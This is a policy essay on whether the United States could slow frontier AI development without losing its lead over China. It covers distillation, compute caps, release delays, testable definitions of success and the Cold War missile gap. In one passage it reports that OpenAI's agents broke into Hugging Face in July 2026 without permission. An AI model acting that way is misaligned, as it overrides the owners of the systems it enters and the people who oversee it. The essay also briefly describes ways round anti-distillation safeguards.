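China is unlikely to slow down by choice. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's technology policy research, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If Chinese developers did slow down, it would be because they had less to learn from.

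Chinese developers currently learn a lot from American models. Developers now teach a model many of its skills by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. This takes a lot of computing power. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms use more than half their computing resources for it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of the trial and error by distilling the finished model, which means training its own model on the finished model's outputs. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

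The Institute for Progress (IFP) tried to estimate how many months distillation takes off America's lead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started from the 13-month lead that America's 16-fold compute advantage should give by itself. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments to estimate that distillation removes about 6.5 of those months. That leaves about 6.5 months, which is close to the measured lead.

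80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is consistent with the arithmetic: if a factor of 16 corresponds to 13 months, a factor of four corresponds to half that, or 6.5 months, because 16 is four times four.

The close match with the measured lead is weaker support than it seems. Anything that helped China by about six months would produce the same match, including better use of chips or the way American compute is split among rival companies. Direct evidence is scarce, and a small model's gain on one mathematics test is weak evidence of how much a frontier model gains. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S.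 AI Companies* (2026) finds that distillation significantly shortens development but does not estimate by how much. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes much distillation meant to make small, cheap models for industry, which does not improve China's position at the frontier.

### Drafting

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where riding close behind someone saves energy by reducing wind resistance. The term covers everything a follower saves by being behind, including through distillation. Chinese laboratories can adopt efficiency tricks that American ones have already shown to work. They can read blog posts about promising techniques, hear gossip from San Francisco, or steal secrets. They can also wait a few months to buy a new set of training tasks, and may then pay a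 tenth of the original price for the same result.

For this reason, ChinaTalk's analyst suspects that drafting as a whole shortens China's lag by a bit more than IFP's 6.5 months. The article puts that lag at six to seven months now, and at 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow the United States closely.

Suppose that drafting always closes half the distance between what China could do alone and what the Americans have done. China alone would be 14 months behind, so with drafting it is seven months behind. Now the United States runs at half speed for a year. China's own research continues at full speed, but the models it learns from improve only half as fast, so its overall speed is 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. Over the year China advances nine months and the United States advances six, which reduces the lead from seven months to four.

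On that assumption, the United States could delay its models by a total of 14 months before China caught up, twice as long as the measured lead suggests. The shorter of Amodei's delays would leave the United States about a month ahead, but China would catch up before the end of a two-year delay.

The result changes if drafting is worth a fixed number of months instead of a share of the distance. Chinese developers would then keep their whole bonus while the Americans slowed, and would advance at nearly full speed until they had almost caught up. A fixed bonus seems less likely, because a follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. But some forms of drafting would continue for a while, since laboratories in Hangzhou would still have months of published American research to work through.

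### Cutting off the copying first

American companies are already making distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue. At OpenAI, hired attackers once recovered the hidden reasoning 54% of the time but now succeed less than 1% of the time.

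Even Anthropic expects distillers to find ways round this. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding agents, because a developer sees every file the agent edits and every test it runs. Chinese laboratories can copy those actions and check the code by running it. China seems to have copied most in coding, which is a concern for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion. The Chinese company MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, and it concentrated on coding agents.

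Many supporters of pacing want to widen the lead first and then slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports hearing this repeatedly in Washington. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody gave her a clear answer.

If drafting closes half the distance, American companies would increase their lead from seven months to 14 by stopping all of it. China would then be working alone, so an American slowdown would no longer slow it down. After a year at half speed, the American lead would be eight months, compared with four if drafting continued. But China would still draw level once the total American delay reached 14 months. Stopping drafting is valuable because it makes the lead larger for as long as it lasts, but it doesn't allow a longer slowdown. Tighter chip controls could, because they slow the work that China does alone.

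### A cap on research compute

ChinaTalk builds on earlier work by the AI Futures Project, Forethought and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment on how the United States might pace AI development. It considers what would happen to China if Washington limited American laboratories' research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to do research. It concludes that the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

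One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a lab can give up a large share of its compute and lose only a step or two. As a rough guide, if 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, as IFP estimates, each halving of compute shortens the lead by 3.25 months before accounting for drafting, and by about half that after.

| American compute in use | Ratio to China | Lead from compute alone | Lead after distillation recovers half |
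|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months |
| A sixteenth | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows where the lead would settle if American compute fell once and then grew at its usual rate. A cap that stopped compute from growing would be much harsher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links how quickly AI takes on longer tasks to how quickly compute grows. On that view, a laboratory that halves its compute is set back once and then resumes its old speed, while one whose compute stays level keeps falling further behind its old path. A law that fixed the number of chips would therefore become stricter every year.

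Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead far less than either. An Astral Codex Ten essay puts their cost at 1 to 2%. If that made American laboratories 2% slower, they would lose about a week of lead over a year, even if China didn't slow down. The same essay estimates that ten times the compute is worth one to two years of lead, compared with about 11 months at IFP's rate. On the essay's estimate, a smaller American compute advantage would be enough to offset the loss.

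### Holding models back

ChinaTalk also looks at laboratories that keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each model. It argues the delay would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it, because Chinese developers would have only older models to distil.

If American companies held back every model for six months before releasing it, Chinese companies would be learning from models that were already half a year old. Under the half-the-distance assumption, China would settle about ten months behind the best American model, up from seven, but only four months behind the best one on sale. A newspaper that compared public models would report that China was catching up when it was falling further behind.

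Officials in Washington would have to put up with those headlines, and American companies would lose sales. ChinaTalk expects that loss but doubts that all the revenue would go to Chinese competitors. The armed forces might welcome a delay. Elbaum proposes a staggered release that would give the Pentagon exclusive use of a breakthrough model for some time before the public gets it.

The two policies work better together. A year at half speed with a six-month hold on releases would leave a lead of about 5.5 months, compared with four months without the hold.

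### Forethought's case for affording it

Parrack, writing for Forethought, thinks the United States has enough of a lead to pace AI development because its real advantage is several years of compute, not a few months of research. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only how it would affect national security.

He credits a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one and perhaps 1.9 times the research speed. The speed advantage is smaller because experiments often have to wait for the results of other experiments. If relative speed is relative compute raised to some power *a*, then 3.5 to the power *a* is 1.9, and *a* = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51, so speed grows roughly as the square root of compute.

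Nobody knows the exponent well, so the table tries others.

| Exponent | Speed from 3.5 times the compute | Speed on half the compute | Compute needed for half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.62 | 37% |

With Parrack's exponent, a laboratory would have to give up about three-quarters of its research compute to work at half speed, which would free many chips for other uses. In its August 2026 report on automated research, IFP proposes that if such research crosses a danger threshold, companies should move compute and staff from it to either spreading AI through the economy or making further automation safer.

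One of Parrack's conclusions holds whatever the exponent is, because equal compute always gives equal research speed. An American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could match that laboratory's speed with 1 ÷ 3.5, or 29%, of its own compute. It could use twice as much compute as the Chinese laboratory, extend its lead, and still have over 40% of its own compute left for safety and security.

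But his rule is hard to reconcile with the past three years. If American laboratories had been working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead would have grown by more than five months every year. Instead it has averaged around seven months. Drafting could explain the difference. China's own research would then supply 0.53 of its present speed (1 ÷ 1.9) and drafting the other 0.47. If the Americans slowed by half and drafting fell by the same proportion, China would run at about 0.76 of its present speed. That is close to the 0.75 implied by IFP's estimate, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both figures assume that a slower leader gives a follower proportionally less to copy. If drafting continued unchanged, equal budgets would not produce equal speeds, and China would gain on the Americans.

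Parrack gives further reasons to value a lead in compute above a lead in months. Theft or distillation could erase a lead in months almost overnight, but neither can copy a data centre. As AI gets better at research, chips also do more of the work that used to need scarce people. The nine-to-one American advantage in running finished models could also grow. If China had one unit of compute and put half of it into research, and the United States had nine and matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China 0.5, a ratio of about 17 to one.

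This argument is good for a government that wants AI to do as much work as possible in its economy or army, but much weaker for one that needs to repair its software before a capable Chinese model arrives, since that goal depends on when the model arrives.

Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow a laboratory down at all, because haste causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks to months on failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If a laboratory working at full speed loses two months a year to setbacks, its average speed is 0.83 of full speed, and a careful laboratory running steadily at 0.9 would beat it. Few laboratories lose half their time to setbacks, though, so avoiding them can't make up for running at half speed.

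### When the estimates would fail

China might pool its compute. The AI Futures Project assumes that it would put nearly all its chips into one effort while the Americans barely combined theirs. On Parrack's figures, the United States has nine units of compute to China's one. If five American laboratories split half of their country's compute equally, each has 0.9 units, slightly less than a single Chinese project with the whole of China's compute. An American laboratory at half speed would then lose almost all of a seven-month lead within a year, even if China got nothing from drafting. Pooling is a serious objection to Parrack's case, and he lists it himself.

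To pool its compute, Beijing would also have to take chips away from the factories and offices where it wants AI to spread. Chips from different makers are hard to combine, too. DeepSeek is having to rewrite its software to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A large Chinese pooling effort would probably be visible, and the United States could respond by lifting its limits or pooling its own compute.

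Export controls have failed before. Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, recounts how TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a front company. The dies gave China the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, far more than smugglers had ever brought in. At IFP's rate, a failure that doubled China's compute would shrink the US lead by about 1.6 months after accounting for distillation. That would make a slowdown harder but not impossible. A long slowdown is riskier, because China is learning to make its own chips. The AI Futures Project thinks it may make them in significant numbers in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, or the late 2030s if enforcement is strict. A one-year slowdown that began in 2027 would end well before either date.

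Theft is worse, because it could erase the lead in a day and the formula has no term for it. Pacing makes a stolen copy useful for longer, since the next American model takes longer to arrive. Pacing also gives companies time to improve their security, which Parrack counts as one of its main benefits, but this helps only if they use the time.

China might also be able to do without American models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, points out that American laboratories get training data by paying companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts in medicine or mathematics to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do the same. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One reported reason was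 to avoid trouble with Washington. Another was that copying Claude would let ByteDance catch up but make it hard to get ahead.

If other companies followed ByteDance, China might fall further behind for a while as it paid for data it used to get cheaply. After that, an American slowdown would do little to delay it. Elly Rostoum, in *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, thinks Americans already blame distillation for too much and should out-build China instead.

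Better techniques alone are unlikely to make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a new technique narrows the gap only if it helps the laboratory with less compute more than it helps its rival. If both adopt it, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Chinese laboratories publish many of their best ideas, so American laboratories adopt them quickly.

Followers benefit because reproducing an existing capability takes less compute over time. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level falls about sixtyfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the compute would need about eight months to match the leader, compared with IFP's 13. A critic replied that the estimate depends on a few models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used far more compute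 than they needed, so almost any later model looked efficient beside them. Some of the reduction also comes from followers using methods that the leader has published or shown to work in the meantime.

The hardest case is an intelligence explosion, since speeds would then depend on who was ahead. Suppose the United States is halfway through its slow year, with 5.5 months of lead left, when China automates its research and jumps to speed 3. China would draw level in a little over two months. The United States would presumably have reached the same point earlier and chosen not to go past it, giving China the chance to catch up. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* says that its model stops working once AI can speed up research without more chips, and the formula has the same limit.

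The evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is mixed. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests show its Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier ones, while Epoch's independent scores showed no acceleration as of August 2026. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, worries that each American model that Chinese developers distil brings them closer to the point where this speedup begins. RAND observes that people rely mostly on intuition when they predict whether early leads will fade or become permanent. A government that slowed development would need to watch for the automation of AI research in both countries and be ready to change its mind within weeks.

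### The speed nobody has measured

Unless there is an intelligence explosion, how much lead America would lose in a slowdown depends most on how much China would slow down too. An error of 0.25 in China's speed changes the estimate by three months after one year and six months after two. An error of two months in the starting lead changes it by two months, however long the slowdown lasts. Most of the other objections matter because, if correct, they mean China would move faster.

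The crackdown on distillation may provide some evidence. If Chinese laboratories really close half the gap by learning from American models, the American lead should grow well beyond seven months during 2027, provided that the new defences hold. If the lead stays where it is, Chinese laboratories have found other sources to learn from, and a slowdown would shrink the lead by close to a month for every month of delay. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the gap might widen to nine months, and that Zhipu had allegedly postponed releases. But the United States had also just restricted chip rentals in Asia, so it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

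Slowing to half speed for three months would reduce the US lead by at most a month and a half, so a short trial would risk little. But it wouldn't show whether China had slowed too. By the end of the trial, China's score on Epoch's index would be less than one point lower at 0.75 speed than at full speed, and Epoch treats scores that close as equal.

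## Writing a definition of success that can be tested

A government can take nine steps to turn a vague aim, such as beating China at AI, into a testable definition of success. Suppose Congress wants American hospitals to withstand Chinese cyberattacks.

1. State the outcome. Hospitals keep treating patients during an attack. Patients would notice this, as they would not notice a model's score.
2. Name the rival and the comparison. The rival is China, but the comparison is between its hackers' best model and American hospitals' defences. "Ahead" would be too vague here. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford suggests defining a country's lead as the tasks a skilled user can do with its models but not with the other country's. On that definition both countries lead, because some users need a strong model that runs on their own machines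 without the developer's permission, and China offers more of those.
3. Set a date. The hospitals have to pass surprise tests throughout 2029. A single day can mislead, since, as Bauschard points out, an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October.
4. Give the theory of victory. This one is denial: attacks fail because hospitals have repaired their software and can work from backups. China might respond by tricking staff into giving away passwords, so the tests have to include that.
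5. Choose a few indicators. Hired testers attack 200 randomly chosen hospitals with the best model they can get, then count how many keep treating patients. Bauschard suggests asking whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures and will outlast the next model release.
6. Fix thresholds for success and failure. Success is at least 190 hospitals and failure is fewer than 150. Any number in between is neither.
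7. Set a limit on acceptable harm. No test may interrupt a patient's treatment, and the programme may cost at most $3 billion.
8. Name who measures. The testers work for somebody who neither runs hospitals nor sells them software.
9. Say what evidence would change the goal. If hackers began cutting off hospitals' electricity instead, Congress would have to protect power companies too.

Officials are often tempted to start with the fifth step because somebody already publishes the numbers. They then have to guess at a threshold, since they can work out how much is enough only from the theory of victory.

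### Three definitions and three verdicts

Here are three of the goals discussed so far, each written as one testable sentence for the United States. The dates and thresholds are illustrative.

- **Frontier lead.** From 2027 to 2029, the best American model on sale averages at least six months ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch AI's index, so that Americans can repair their software first; an average below three months is failure.
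- **Share of use.** In 2029, American developers earn at least half of what the world pays for AI models and account for at least half of all downloads of open-weight models, so that other countries build on American technology; trailing Chinese developers on both is failure.
- **Net benefit.** From 2027 to 2029, AI brings Americans at least $100 billion a year more in benefits than it costs them, and no American developer's AI breaks into outsiders' computers without permission; a net loss or a single break-in is failure.

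The table adds the parts of each definition that don't fit in the sentences and shows what the result would be if the deadline had already arrived.

| | Frontier lead | Share of use | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of victory | Denial: repairs come before attacks | Dominance: customers find it costly to leave American models | No rival to defeat; the comparison is with America without AI |
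| Who measures | Epoch AI | Auditors with access to company accounts and download records | A statistics office for benefits, outside evaluators for break-ins |
| What would change the goal | New models arriving at shrinking intervals without extra chips | Customers switching between countries' models with little trouble | A rival able to defeat American defences with AI |
| Verdict on 2026 figures | Met | Neither met nor failed | Failed |

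The frontier-lead goal is met because Epoch's average for the lead since 2023 is seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a similar figure of six and a half months. But the margin is small, and an official who measured the lead only on the day Kimi K3 came out would have found 4.4 months, which counts as neither success nor failure.

If share of use is measured by revenue, the United States does very well. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which gives the two American companies about 91% of the eight companies' combined revenue. But the United States trails China in downloads. In the MIT and Hugging Face count, American developers had just under 16%, slightly less than Chinese developers. Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone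 have more than half of worldwide downloads. The American share is below half in both cases, but these download figures can't describe the same count, so a real definition would have to specify one.

Nobody can yet score the first half of the net-benefit goal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued generative AI at about $172 billion a year to American users, but there is no matching total for the damage AI does. Subtracting the $286 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025 would be wrong, because much of that money pays for equipment that will last for years. The verdict doesn't depend on these figures, because OpenAI's agents breached the safety floor when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

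The first two definitions skip the seventh step, as supporters of those goals often do. If they included the same limit on harm, both would fail too. The verdict therefore depends at least as much on that limit as on the state of the technology.

The choice of definition also determines whether a slowdown looks like a mistake. In the earlier example of a year at half speed, the American lead fell from seven months to four, and a four-month lead would no longer meet the frontier-lead goal. But the slowdown might help the country meet the net-benefit goal if the laboratories used the year to learn how to control their agents.

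### When no lead is enough

A definition of success can fail because its measure changes, as when Sacks switched from compute to market share within five weeks. A more serious failure is to name a rival and an indicator but no number that would count as enough. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), for example, Bessent said that China was trailing substantially and added, "We want to make sure that we keep that lead," without saying how large a lead would be enough.

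Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, raised this problem by asking people in Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?" Judging by the policies meant to slow China down, she thinks their unstated answer is "the larger, the better", which would mean that no lead is ever large enough to justify slowing down.

She thinks the cause is more psychological than technical. China has trailed on capability tests throughout the past year, but many Americans still believe it is catching up or winning. She traces this to six perceptions of Chinese advantage, three about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and three about what comes out of it (commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion). People who believe China is ahead on the last three argue that the frontier is America's only advantage, so the country must not lose any of that advantage.

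Qian uses a broader count to answer stories about researchers returning to China. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. These figures are good evidence against a general exodus, but they don't cover graduates who never leave China, and 80,000 Hours says a growing number of top researchers are staying there.

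China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that power is little use for AI without advanced chips. Yao Shunyu, one of the best-known returnees, who left OpenAI and now works at Tencent, agrees about the bottleneck. He said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that China was strong in electricity but held back by chip production and software, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Qian's other point, that China has less electricity per person, is weaker, because data centres need spare capacity, however many people live nearby. If China solved its chip problem, its electricity would become a real advantage.

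Qian disputes the argument that China's surveillance and control of the internet give its developers more data to train on. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their data, so Chinese and American laboratories train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Raw data also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining, the stage that uses it, took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to take 7% by late 2026. Later stages need specialised data, which Chinese laboratories still buy, though China has the experts to produce its own.

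Qian argues that people who hold these beliefs mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the overall situation. Her argument is strongest on inputs. China does lead in open-weight downloads, but that is little evidence of whether Chinese developers could overtake American ones during a slowdown.

Some Chinese developers rate their own chances lower than the Americans who fear them do. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, saw a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Developers who want more chips have a reason to stress how far behind they are, but they also need to impress investors.

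The best reply to Qian is that security planners have to allow for what benchmarks miss. Six months after Lin's forecast, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that Americans had thought they were pulling further ahead until recent Chinese models shattered "that illusion". The alarm was partly premature. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Still, K3 would have been a bad surprise for a planner who had relied on the scores from June.

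I think the reply justifies a margin for error, but only if planners specify it in months. Suppose Americans need six months to repair their software. Planners might add two months for Chinese models that nobody outside China has seen and one for a surprise like K3, for a total of nine. The measured lead of seven months would then be too short, and Washington would have a reason to widen it before slowing down. But planners should also count unreleased American models, which benchmarks miss. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for those models would bring the lead to exactly nine. A planner who still thought the lead was too short would have to name another danger and say how many months to add for it.

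### The missile gap

Americans have acted on a badly measured gap before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were building a dangerous lead in missiles that could reach the United States.

| Who estimated, and when | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers in 1961 |
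|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | About 200 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 |
| Combined intelligence agencies, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Combined intelligence agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| US Air Force, dissenting, September 1961 | About 50 |
| The journalist Fred Kaplan, looking back | 4 |

Bird and Bird give the 1960 estimates in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. A September 1961 memo to the head of the intelligence agencies, published by the State Department, listed views ranging from "a few" launchers to 125. Later that month the agencies made what they called a "sharp downward revision", which is printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961).

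Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap, and Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, took office in January 1961 intending to close it. Within about a month, McNamara found that the gap favoured the United States, as he recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*. He estimated that the United States had about 6,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 300, counting every type of strategic nuclear weapon.

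Part of the error came from comparing unlike things. American intelligence estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and critics compared that estimate with the number the United States planned to build, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. People make a similar mistake when they compare Beijing's targets for AI with what American companies have already done.

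The estimators also had a stake in the estimates. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, consistently gave the highest figures. McNamara believed it had misread the evidence in good faith, which is quite possible, because people can reach convenient conclusions without lying. The eighth step therefore requires a measurer with nothing to gain from the result.

The fear also persisted after its original evidence was discredited. Before the missile gap, Americans feared a bomber gap, encouraged by a 1955 Soviet air show at which the same aircraft flew past foreign observers repeatedly. American analysts expected 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. When the CIA showed that Soviet factories couldn't be making that many, others concluded that the Soviets must be building missiles instead, and Kaplan says in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the figure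 stayed at 500. Similarly, Qian describes how each answer about China's chips or talent leads to a new worry about its electricity or data.

Kennedy's defence was that "in an age of uncertainty" he wanted the country to err on the side of security. He had a point. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* noted that Americans had underestimated Soviet technology before, and a president who wrongly assumed the Soviets were bluffing could have lost a war. But this caution also had a downside. After the launches of 1957, Washington started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown that the country was building things it didn't need.

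The Soviet threat was still real. The September 1961 estimate that cut the number of intercontinental launchers also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. Americans had good reason to worry about an attack on Paris, but not about a disarming attack on American bases. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reports that McNamara told reporters that counting missiles was the wrong way to judge either side's strength. The same objection applies to measuring a lead in frontier AI in months.

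American officials know much more about Chinese AI today than they knew about Soviet missiles in 1957. They needed satellites to show that there were no hidden launch sites, and the first fully successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights. CAISI can now download and test most of China's leading models. Unreleased models and hidden data centres are harder to see, so some margin for error is still reasonable.

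### When vagueness helps

Governments sometimes have good reasons not to publish a precise definition. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. The vague boast let him appear strong without spending much. The historian Tim Naftali explains in the JFK Library discussion that Khrushchev feared the Americans would exploit Soviet weakness and wanted to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumer goods.

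The boasting worked only for a while. It helped persuade Americans to build more weapons, and the new intelligence exposed the bluff in 1961, just as the Berlin crisis was coming to a head. A country that exaggerates its AI could likewise provoke its rivals into an effort that leaves it further behind.

Vagueness is more useful in bargaining. Suppose Washington is willing to relax its chip controls as long as the American lead stays above six months. If Beijing learns this, it can hold out for concessions that reduce the lead to just over six months. Washington should know its limit but keep it private, as a person selling a house does with the lowest price she would accept.

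A government may also want to be vague about what would make it retaliate. If the White House promised to respond to any AI-assisted attack that did more than $1 billion of damage, Chinese hackers could do $900 million of damage and expect no response. Vague wording can also help countries sign a first agreement when they would not agree on details. Trump and Xi's "minimum guardrails" may be useful in this way, but only if officials later define them.

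None of these reasons applies to a government's own planning. Officials can write down a threshold with a date and file it with the congressional intelligence committees, while publishing only the general aim. The committees would then know if officials lowered the threshold after a bad year. Officials can also keep test questions secret so that nobody tunes a model to them.

Secrecy can still keep a government from answering its critics in public. Eisenhower had evidence from spy planes that cast doubt on the missile gap, but he couldn't use it to answer Kennedy because he kept the flights secret. Voters heard leaked Air Force figures instead. A secret definition of success should therefore have a publication date, preferably before the next election.
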